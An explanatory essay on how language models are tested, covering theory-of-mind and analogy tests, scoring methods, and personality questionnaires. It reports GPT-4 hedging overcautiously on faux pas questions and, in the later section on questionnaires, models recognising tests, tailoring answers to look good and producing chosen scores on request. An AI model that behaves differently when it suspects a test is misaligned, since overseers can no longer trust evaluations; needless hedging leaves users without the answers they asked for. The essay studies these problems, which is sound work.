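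GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which the researchers tested in April 2023, recognised that Jill would be hurt. When asked what Lisa knew, they usually replied that the story did not say. Only 2 of 349 responses said that the character knew. But the scorers gave "unclear" no more credit than "yes", so GPT-4 scored well below the human sample and GPT-3.5 scored close to zero.

GPT-4's usual reply is literally true. But someone who knew the curtains were new would be unlikely to say what Lisa said, and the tester knows that the story doesn't settle the question. A cooperative listener would conclude that the tester wants the best explanation. If so, GPT-4 misunderstood the tester rather than Lisa. Luria's villager failed in much the same way when he would not vouch for bears he had never seen.

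Strachan and colleagues considered three possible reasons for GPT-4's errors. It might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might rate several explanations as equally likely, or it might identify the likeliest one without committing to it. To test these, they asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 answered correctly every time. GPT-3.5 also improved, although it still failed to recognise the faux pas in about 9% of cases. The researchers suggest that training meant to stop the models from making things up had made them overcautious, but they did not test this.

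### A test where the answer is always "no"

LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta that the researchers tested in October and November 2023, did worst of the three models on most of the other tests but beat people on this one. It answered every question correctly in all but one of its 15 sessions. However, every story in the test contains a faux pas, so the correct answer is always that the speaker didn't know. A model that always gave that answer would get full marks without using the story. The same doubt applies to GPT-4's perfect score on the reworded question.

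The researchers therefore wrote three versions of each of six new stories. In one version the remark suggested that the speaker did not know the relevant fact, in another it suggested that the speaker did, and the third was neutral. They gave 900 people one item each. People and GPT-4 both said "knew" more often when the story suggested it. LLaMA2-70B's answers to that version did not differ significantly from its answers to the neutral one, and it reported an offensive remark in every story, whether or not there was one.

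GPT-4 answered that it could not tell in 42 of its 90 responses to the neutral stories, compared with 28 of 303 for people. Its answers were far more cautious than people's, but these stories did leave the matter open. The original key rewarded LLaMA2-70B's bias and penalised GPT-4's caution.

### Asking for the single most likely answer

The newer study *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues, 2026) scored correctness and caution separately, using an adult version of the faux pas test in English and German. The researchers prompted the model to give the single most likely answer and to put itself in the characters' shoes. Two raters marked each answer as right or wrong and also noted words such as "maybe".

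GPT-4 earned 92% of the points in both languages, close to the 95% that 59 adults earned in an earlier study. It had scored about 60% in Strachan and colleagues' study. But 30% to 42% of the answers, depending on the model and language, still contained a marker of uncertainty. On another test, in which subjects explain why a character said something, such markers appeared in nearly a third of GPT-4's answers and about 6% of people's.

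Holl-Etten and colleagues published their study in January 2026 but collected the data in November 2023 from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the comparison is not evidence that newer models have improved. It mostly shows how much a score can depend on the protocol, but it cannot isolate the effect of the prompt, because the stories, questions and scoring key also differed. The key is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Strachan and colleagues had also tried giving credit for hedged answers, and this raised GPT's scores only slightly. Holl-Etten and colleagues note that OpenAI has since released GPT-5, whose theory of mind still needs systematic testing.

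### Difficulties that come from the way of asking

A task demand is a difficulty that comes from how an ability is tested, not from the ability itself. The idea comes from research on children, who may fail a test because they misunderstand the question, forget part of it or can't hold back a tempting reply. Hu and Frank applied it to AI in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024). They distinguish reducing task demands from making a test easier. Larger numbers make the arithmetic in a test harder, for example, while turning the sums into stories about apples adds a reading task.

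They compared two ways of measuring each of four abilities:

| Ability | Example | Higher demands | Lower demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Complete a pattern of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Reflective reasoning | A chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more. What does the coat cost? | Write the price | Compare the probabilities of $1.50 (correct) and $3 (tempting) |
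| Word prediction | Predict the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next, then measure the right word's probability | Measure the right word's probability directly after the passage |
| Grammar | "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "that chairs" | Ask which sentence is more correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

Hu and Frank tested 13 open base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models generally did better on tests with lower demands, and the gap was usually larger for smaller models. But the gap hardly changed with size in the Pythia family, and for reflective reasoning its relationship with size was not statistically significant.

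They also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training. On digit patterns and word prediction, the model performed well earlier in training when tested with the lower-demand method. A developer who used only the higher-demand method might therefore conclude that an ability appeared late in training, when the model had it earlier but could not yet cope with the question.

Lower demands can also make a model look better than it is. In the problem about the coat, small models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but they gave unusual answers a higher probability than either. Suppose a model gives the correct price, $1.50, a probability of 2%, the tempting price, $3, a probability of 1%, and all other answers the remaining 97%. It passes a comparison of the two prices but would almost never write the correct one.

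A gap between choosing and producing an answer also appears in a much stronger model. *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) describes a set of word puzzles, including 69 that OpenAI's o1 solved but DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, never did. When shown o1's correct answer next to a wrong one, DeepSeek-R1 picked the correct one 96% of the time. People also find it easier to recognise the solution to a crossword clue than to think of it. But the point of a puzzle is to find the answer, so this gap doesn't show that it's unfair to ask the model to produce one.

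### Three ways to score the same choice

The analogy about hands and gloves might offer fixed options, such as "A. toe, B. shoe, C. leg, D. floor". Even then, testers have several ways to decide which one the model chose.

- With generated text, the model writes a reply, and a person or program works out which option it means.
- With answer probability, the tester leaves out the list and compares how much probability the model gives to "toe", "shoe", "leg" and "floor" after the question.
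- With option labels, the tester shows the list and compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token.

Longer answers also tend to get lower probabilities, because they contain more tokens and the token probabilities are multiplied together. Suppose a model gives "shoe" a probability of 30%, but splits "slipper" into two tokens and gives each 50%. "Slipper" then gets 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, and "shoe" ranks higher. To correct for length, some testers average the logarithms of the token probabilities, as in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025). On that measure "slipper" scores 50% and ranks higher. Hu and Frank used totals for the digit patterns and averages for problems like the one about the coat, where the possible answers differ in length.

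Scoring a chat model by the first token of its reply causes a different problem, because chat models often start with a remark such as "Sure" instead of an option label. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that the most probable label differed from the written answer more than 60% of the time for Llama2-7b-Chat. A reply can also start with a letter that isn't meant as a label. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which this method would record as A.

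The effect on scores can be large. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares two ways of scoring the same models on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge with four options per question:

| Model | Scored by written answer | Scored by first token | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 | 53.6% | 53.2% | 0.4 |
| Gemma-7b-Inst | 50.8% | 30.2% | 20.6 |
| Llama2-13b-Chat | 47.6% | 40.2% | 7.4 |
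| Llama2-7b-Chat | 43.1% | 34.9% | 8.2 |

Guessing would score 25%, so Gemma-7b-Inst seems to know almost nothing by one method and a moderate amount by the other. Its rank also changes between methods, from last to second.

However, reading the written answer is not always the best way to score a model. In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) rescored four models on the items about hints, jokes and irony that Hu, Floyd and colleagues used in 2023. Scoring by option labels gave the best overall results for three of the models, while scoring written answers was slightly better for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. For text-davinci-002, the best method varied by item type. The choice of method seemed to matter more for weaker models. Such variation lets researchers pick a method that supports the conclusion they prefer, perhaps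 without realising it.

### Species-fair comparisons

The same test procedure can present different obstacles to people and models. A species-fair comparison gives each kind of subject equivalent conditions and obstacles. The idea is familiar from animal research. An animal that sees a mark on its face in a mirror and ignores it may not recognise itself, or it may not care about the mark.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that AI researchers apply this caution unevenly. Researchers readily suspect that a model has succeeded without the ability being tested, but seldom ask whether it has failed despite having that ability. Millière and Rathkopf call the habit of always treating failure as a lack of ability "auxiliary oversight". One of their examples is the grammar study that Lampinen reran, in which only the human participants had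 been prepared for the task.

Giving people and models the same materials is not enough to make a comparison fair either. Strachan and colleagues tried to make theirs species-fair by presenting the items to both in the same written form, one at a time. GPT-4 still had a difficulty with the question "Did Lisa know?" that most people did not have.

A model may also fail a test because it is allowed too little computation. A student may fail to solve a problem in her head but manage it with pen and paper, and many models do better when they can write out intermediate steps. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can instead repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because "the ___ were too big". After a few rounds of processing it favoured "jars", but after more rounds it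 favoured "glow sticks". A tester who allowed only a few rounds would have concluded that the model could not understand the sentence.

Obstacles can also lie inside the model. Small networks trained on a type of arithmetic sometimes learn a general method but still make mistakes because answers they memorised earlier interfere with it. A test score alone would not reveal this, so Millière and Rathkopf want researchers to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

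### Shuffled alphabets and counting

The main dispute over such obstacles concerns letter-string analogies, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed as a simple way to study how people make analogies. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, most people say i j k l should change to i j k m. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 students on most types of these problems. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected it might be repeating its training data and gave it the problems with a shuffled alphabet. GPT-3 then did much worse than people on nearly every type.

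In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger test with 263 people and three GPT models. Some alphabets had between 2 and 20 letters out of place, and others used symbols instead of letters. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed roughly constant across the alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell. Averaged over all alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. On the hardest problems, both people and models did badly on every alphabet.

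In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argued that language models struggle with the shuffled problems because solving them requires working out each letter's position in the new alphabet, and the models are bad at counting items in a list. When they tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, it did about as well as people. In one problem, q a h v changed to q a h m, and GPT-4 had to change k w b f in the same way. It wrote a program to number the letters, found that the last one had moved two places along the shuffled alphabet, and correctly answered k w b t.

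The two versions also differed in how they reasoned. The prompt for GPT-4 without code told it to give only the answer, while the version with code usually reasoned step by step, so some of the improvement may come from the reasoning. The version with code also sometimes refused to answer because the pattern was too uncertain, and Webb and colleagues asked again until it gave an answer. The best evidence for their explanation is one type of problem on which GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong. It had used code to measure the gap between letters only in the one it got right.

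Lewis and Mitchell reply that a solver can find the letter after b without knowing that b is the sixth letter. They had checked that the models could do this. Even for letters that were out of place, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous one 97% of the time. Millière and Rathkopf answer that a solver must still keep track of how many steps to take, which may be easier for people because they can look back at the alphabet.

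Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, provide evidence for both sides. They gave simple problems to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Subjects | Latin alphabet | Greek alphabet | List of symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
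| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

In a separate check, the models were worse at finding a letter two places away than one place away, as the counting explanation predicts. But Claude 3.5 did about equally well on this check with all three alphabets, while its analogy score fell from 68% to 46%, so difficulty finding the right letter can't explain the whole decline. These models were limited to ten tokens per answer, which left no room to work through a problem.

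Counting is even less likely to explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They took a grid of digits with one missing and moved the gap from the bottom right corner to a random position. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could locate the gap in all nine positions of a simple grid.

The scoring key can also mark valid answers wrong. In one problem, x k l y w changes to x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. For h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j, but the key accepts only the sorted answer. Of the 50 errors that GPT-4 made with code, 23 followed a valid alternative rule. Webb and colleagues report a similar proportion for people in Lewis and Mitchell's data. The key therefore underestimates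 both GPT-4 and people, as the glove item does if it accepts "shoe" but not "sock".

### When coping with the format is part of the ability

Critics can reply that having an ability includes coping with an unfamiliar format. Someone who understands "the next letter" should be able to apply the idea to a new alphabet, and eight-year-olds can. If a model succeeds only with the right prompt or a programming tool, its ability is at least narrower than theirs. Lewis and Mitchell used variations because they think a system with robust abstract reasoning should not be much affected by them.

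Letting a model reason at length doesn't always help. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, tested two reasoning models on text versions of Raven's matrices, a classic intelligence test in which subjects complete a pattern. They then made the patterns longer, widened the range of values and simulated uncertainty about what the subject sees. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 86.6% to 17.0%, although it wrote 3.4 times as much reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 80.6% to 23.2%. Longer patterns make the reasoning itself harder, so under Hu and Frank's distinction, task demands don't explain the whole drop. Whether the simulated uncertainty is an unfair obstacle depends on whether the test is meant to measure reasoning from clear or uncertain information.

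Defenders can also excuse a weak model's failures indefinitely, blaming the wording, then counting, then the length of the answer. Larsen made the same complaint about claims that children have a hidden understanding of conservation. Each excuse therefore needs its own evidence. There is such evidence that caution explains GPT-4's errors on the faux pas test, because rewording one question removed the errors and the control stories showed that GPT-4 was not simply attributing ignorance to everyone. The counting explanation has partial support. For picture puzzles, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) attributes the models' failures mainly to poor vision rather than poor reasoning.

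Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing an ability because a model exercises it differently from people. A model that had learned a general method for adding would be able to add, even if no human used that method, whereas one that had only memorised a long list of sums would not. By this standard, writing code to find a letter's position is a legitimate way to solve the problem, but the resulting score measures GPT-4 with a programming tool and is little evidence of what GPT-4 can do without one.

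How much an obstacle matters also depends on what the score is for. Holl-Etten and colleagues wanted to know whether a chatbot could help autistic people make sense of confusing social situations. An assistant that infers what Lisa knew but keeps answering "maybe" leaves the user to decide what probably happened. Its hedging would be a weakness for that purpose, even if it isn't evidence of whether the assistant has theory of mind.

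## Personality questionnaires and models that recognise a test

Unlike an analogy test, a personality questionnaire has no correct answers, so its scoring key cannot mark a sensible answer wrong. People rate statements about themselves, such as "I worry about things", usually from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and the score for each trait is the average of its ratings. Researchers have often given language models questionnaires on the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and become upset). The scores are meaningful only if certain assumptions about the respondent hold.

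### What a questionnaire assumes

Personality questionnaires assume that respondents have a stable self to report on. *Personality testing of large language models* quotes a definition of personality as a "relatively stable, consistent, and enduring internal characteristic". Questionnaires also assume that respondents read the scale alike, so that "agree strongly" means much the same to all of them, and that they give related answers to related items.

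Test developers check the third assumption with reverse-keyed items, which describe the opposite end of a trait. "I am introverted" is a reverse-keyed item for extraversion, and the scorer subtracts the rating from 6 before averaging.

| Respondent | "I am extraverted" | "I am introverted" | Second rating after reversal | Extraversion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extravert | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
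| Someone in between | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Someone who agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Without the second item, the person who agrees with everything would look like an extravert.

Comparing two groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same level of a trait tend to give the same answers whichever group they belong to. In symbols, F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), where the distribution of answers x depends on the trait level w but not on the group v. Suppose a person and a model are equally extraverted, at 3, and each rates two items, the first describing an extravert and the second an introvert. The person rates both items 3, but the model adds a point of agreement to everything and rates both 4. The model then appears more extraverted than the person on the first item and less extraverted on the second, but both differences come from its added agreement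 rather than from extraversion.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with about a million people who had answered a 50-item questionnaire online. Some items were reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates less of the trait. The researchers reversed the ratings for these items and subtracted their average from the average for the rest, so a larger difference meant more agreement with opposite statements. The difference was close to zero for people, 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models. GPT-4's result was not statistically significant, since about one person in nine had a difference at least as large.

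The researchers then had each model answer a 60-item questionnaire as 100 different personas, such as a vegan who works in marketing and practises yoga. In human data, answers to items for the same trait are correlated, and statistical analysis sorts the items into five fairly separate groups. No model's answers produced these five groups.

Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, did not detect the problem. It rises when answers to the items on a scale are more strongly correlated, and testers usually accept values above 0.7. Llama 2 reached 0.94 in one condition, higher than the 0.87 for people.

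The personas are a weak point of this experiment. A few lines about yoga and marketing give little indication of how much someone worries, so the models had to make up most of each personality. But without personas, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave almost identical answers every time, which left too little variation to analyse.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) also argues that invariance often fails between human populations, so it is unreasonable to demand it of simulated people. Sühr and colleagues' figures lend this some support. On an index where 0.95 counts as a good fit, a simple five-trait model scored between 0.24 and 0.58 on the language models' answers, but even on people's answers to a similar questionnaire it scored only 0.71. *GYROval* (2026) notes that researchers who compare countries also disagree about how strict the requirement should be. Still, if invariance fails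 between two human groups, that is a reason to doubt the comparison between them too, and people at least tend to disagree with one of two opposite statements.

### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured this difference with 56 models and a 300-item questionnaire that 20,993 people had also taken. They describe each answer as

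answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, and k is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. The term b is response bias, which pushes every answer in the same direction whatever the item says. Ordinary items then average θ + b and reverse-keyed items 2m − θ + b. The model that answered 4 and 4 above has a trait level of 3 and a bias of 1.

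If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on ordinary items will have low averages on reverse-keyed ones, so the correlation ρ between the two averages will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, ρ will be positive. Bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so bias accounted for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Across all five traits, the ranges were 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models.

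Five of the open models answered every item with the same number. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, did better. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Unlike the three models from 2023, some models in this panel leaned towards disagreeing.

Meyer and colleagues also explain how a high alpha can mislead. Across 29 personality and risk-taking measures, the models' answers were less consistent the more reverse-keyed items a measure contained (r = −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people). Alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, but the consistency almost disappeared on balanced measures.

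However, these percentages describe differences between models. If training had made every model equally calm, the trait would hardly vary, and bias would explain nearly all the remaining differences even though each model really was calm. The panel's average score was near the midpoint on every trait, which is evidence against this, but 46 of the 56 models were open models with at most 70 billion parameters. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports average scores for GPT-5 of 2.11 on neuroticism and 4.69 on conscientiousness, compared with 3.04 and 3.55 for people. A respondent can produce a flattering profile like this by answering as people would like to be seen.

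### More questions, better answers

Psychologists call this tendency social desirability bias. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested for it by changing how many of a questionnaire's 100 items a model saw at once. Each batch went into a new session, so the model could not see earlier ones. GPT-4's average scores were:

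| Trait | One item at a time | 20 items at a time | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Every score moved in the direction most people consider desirable, by 1.20 standard deviations on average. A shift of that size would take an average person past about 88% of the population. Across all the models tested, the shift between one item and ten ranged from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4.

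Paraphrasing the items, changing their order and varying the randomness of the output made little difference. The shift was 1.15 standard deviations when all the items were positively worded and 0.54 when all were reverse-keyed. A tendency to agree with everything would make a model look less open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable on reverse-keyed items, so it cannot fully explain the shift.

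Salecha and colleagues think the models inferred that someone was assessing them. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey from five random items more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was completing a personality survey shifted its answers to single items about as much as showing it five items together did.

The extra items work like Orne's demand characteristics, since they reveal what the test is for. But they may also clarify the task. If a language model is given only "I worry about things" and a scale, it has little indication of whose worries the tester means, and a rating near 3 is a safe reply. Once the extra items reveal that this is a personality survey, the model can infer that it should answer as someone with a personality. The experiment shows that the extra items change the answers, but not whether they do so by leading the model to try to look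 good or by clarifying what it is supposed to do.

These results are compatible with Meyer and colleagues' findings. In their main analysis, they gave each model one item at a time, the condition in which Salecha and colleagues found the least socially desirable answers. A socially desirable profile would also count as a trait in Meyer and colleagues' equation, because it pushes answers to ordinary and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions.

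### How often models recognise a test

Later models can reproduce the content and scoring of these questionnaires well. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song et al., 2025) tested 21 models on four popular questionnaires. GPT-5 matched items to the traits they measure almost perfectly and filled in a missing keyword correctly 79% of the time. When the models were asked to answer so as to get a particular score, GPT-5 missed it by 0.10 points on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.47, while random answers would miss by about two.

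When a model can produce a chosen score on request, testers lose a protection they have with most people, who don't know the scoring key. A model can do some of this without having memorised the questionnaire, since anyone who knows the word "neuroticism" can guess what "I worry about things" measures. Hitting a score on request doesn't show that a model aims for one when nobody asks.

Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, by asking the models which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing gives 50%. Scores ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest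 model from each of three companies scored higher than that company's older ones.

The researchers treat these figures as an upper bound, because the question itself introduces the idea of a test. The models also relied partly on style. All of them rated real conversations as less test-like when Claude had written the replies than when GPT or Gemini had.

Models mention tests much less often when nobody asks about them. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in less than 5% of their written reasoning in every condition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that internal activity in six open models separated tests from real conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on an honesty test gave no sign that the model recognised a test, and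 the internal activity hardly predicted which outputs would. A model that doesn't mention a test may therefore still have recognised it.

The rate may be rising. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

### Whether recognising a test changes the answers

*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. The note reduced the bias in almost all the models, which suggests that they had not already been answering as if in a test. If they had, the note should have changed nothing.

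Noticing a test without being told seems to matter less. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises two other studies from 2026. One found that reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. The other found that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition. Anthropic likewise saw "only modest behavioral effects" in Claude Sonnet 5. However, Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model because it mentioned being tested so often.

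These findings may be compatible. A cooperative reader will assume that the user included a note for a reason and look for a way to act on it, whereas a passing remark in the model's own reasoning is not a request. But none of these results comes from a personality questionnaire, so they don't show whether a model from late 2026 would still shift by a full standard deviation, as GPT-4 did.

### The case for AI psychometrics

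Other researchers think that psychologists' methods can work with AI if testers check validity properly. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 a 13-item questionnaire about product recommendations on Amazon. The items cover how useful the recommendations are, how easy they are to use, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying from Amazon.

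To get varied answers from a single model, the researchers picked one item at random and filled in a random answer. The model then answered the remaining items one by one, with all the previous answers in view. They did this 500 times with each model and compared the results with those of 248 Amazon customers, using four kinds of validity:

- Convergent validity means that items for the same construct go together. All the models passed except LLaMA-2, which fell short on the items about buying.
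- Discriminant validity means that different constructs stay distinct. All four passed.
- Predictive validity here means that usefulness and ease of use predict the intention to buy. They explained 60% of the variation among people, 44% for GPT-4o, 37% for LLaMA-3, and under 20% for the two older models.
- External validity means that these relationships resemble those in human data. Both were positive and statistically significant for people and for every model.

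This is better evidence than a single reliability figure, and the newer models did better than the older ones. But all 13 items are worded positively, and Meyer and colleagues found that response bias makes answers to such items look consistent. A run that starts with a random 7 may continue with high numbers. Bias alone would not easily explain why the three constructs stayed distinct, though, so the models probably recognised which items belonged together.

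The models also match people less closely than the pass marks suggest. Among the customers, ease of use predicted the intention to buy much more strongly than usefulness did (0.65 against 0.22), but for all four models usefulness was the stronger predictor (0.46 against 0.30 for GPT-4o). These figures measure how well some answers predict others on the same questionnaire, not how well they predict actual purchases.

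GPT-4o has never shopped on Amazon, so its answers cannot report its own experience of shopping there. Li, Lin and colleagues present the test as one of "psychological reasoning", which includes the ability to mimic human answers consistently and accurately. Under that definition, the results support the limited claim that the better models can roughly predict which opinions about shopping go together. This ability could help someone draft a questionnaire before trying it on people, but it does not mean that a Big Five score describes the model that produced it.

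### Having a trait, playing a person and giving the right answer

Suppose a model gives "I worry about things" a rating of 1. It may have a trait, meaning only that it behaves calmly in many situations, whether or not it feels anything. It may be simulating how a calm person would respond. Or it may be treating the item as a test and giving the rating that people approve of. All three explanations fit the same score, but each needs different evidence to support it.

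If a questionnaire measures a trait, the trait should also appear in the model's behaviour, and the scores should not depend on the language of the items. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a gap between what models report and what they do, even with a questionnaire designed for language models. It also cites a 2025 study in which scores changed by 5% to 20% when the same item appeared in another language.

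A simulation has to match the people it represents. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) argue in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?* that simulated respondents must produce plausible scores, vary as much as people do, and show the same links between traits. A model could meet or fail this standard whether or not it has a personality of its own.

If a model's answers change when it learns what a questionnaire is for, as GPT-4's did, it is probably tailoring them to the test. It may still have the traits it claims. A company that trains a model to be a calm and conscientious assistant may produce both the behaviour and the habit of claiming it, and the model's answers would then be accurate without being based on how it behaves. Job applicants can also describe themselves accurately while saying what the employer wants to hear.

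Asking a model the same questions repeatedly does not show whether its answers are accurate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes automated interviews in which Mythos 5.1 rated its feelings about its circumstances. The ratings were mildly positive and highly consistent across interviews. But the concern the model raised most often was that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Training could produce consistent ratings whether or not they were accurate, and it could also produce the expression of doubt.

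## Prompts and choices built into the testing apparatus

Before an AI system receives a test item, engineers decide what information to send it, in what form, and how much of the session it will remember. AI researchers argued about such choices long before language models existed. In the 1980s, researchers who built reasoning programs usually wrote each problem description by hand, and a well-chosen description could contain much of the reasoning the program was supposed to do.

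### Programs that started with the relevant facts

BACON, a program by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and two colleagues, looked for scientific laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, it divided one by the other. If one rose while the other fell, it multiplied them. It stopped when a result was the same in every row. Given each planet's distance from the sun (D) and the time it takes to go round (P), BACON arrived at Kepler's third law, that D³/P² is the same for all planets. With D in multiples of the Earth's distance and P in years, the steps look like this:

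| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so BACON divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies those two to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is constant.

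In *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992), David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that the program BACON had reproduced only the last step of Kepler's discovery, since it received only the two columns of data that the law connects. Kepler took thirteen years. He had a mass of astronomical data, much of it irrelevant or misleading, and he tried for a long time to fit the orbits to the five regular solids.

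In an experiment published in 1990, Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 people the same two columns of numbers without saying what the numbers measured, and four of them found Kepler's law. Simon took this as evidence that ordinary problem-solving can produce scientific discoveries, but it also suggests that the problem is far easier once somebody has picked out the right data.

Chalmers and his coauthors made a similar complaint about the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program that finds analogies. To compare the solar system with an atom, SME received a description of each in logical notation: the sun attracts a planet, the planet revolves around the sun, the nucleus attracts an electron, and so on. It then matched the parts of the two descriptions that had the same structure. The critics thought the hard part was seeing an atom in those terms. They called this "high-level perception" and argued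 that it cannot be separated from reasoning, because which features matter depends on what the analogy is for.

Two of SME's creators, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner, replied with two colleagues in *Analogy Just Looks Like High Level Perception* (1998). They argued that researchers can usefully study matching on its own, and that SME often worked on descriptions that other programs had generated. They also made the same complaint about Copycat, the program the critics preferred. Copycat solves letter-string analogies like those researchers later gave to GPT-3 and GPT-4. It builds its own description of each string, for instance by deciding which letters to group, but Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell had chosen its small domain of letters and supplied concepts such as "successor" and "leftmost".

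The reply is a good defence of studying how people and programs match two descriptions, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that a program given two columns of numbers has repeated Kepler's discovery.

### One item on its way through a language-model test

A language model accepts ordinary text, so testers don't have to translate problems into logical notation. They still make a series of choices, even for an item as short as "Hand is to glove as foot is to ...".

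The system prompt comes first. An instruction such as "Answer with a single word" sets the length of the answer, and mentioning a vocabulary test suggests what kind of word to give. The harness then puts the item into a template, perhaps with "Question:" before it and "Answer:" after it. The tester may also add worked examples, and "Head is to hat as neck is to scarf" would point the model towards clothing. In 2021, Tony Zhao and colleagues found that reordering the worked examples in a prompt could raise the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 54% to 93% when it judged whether film reviews were positive, a task where guessing gives 50%.

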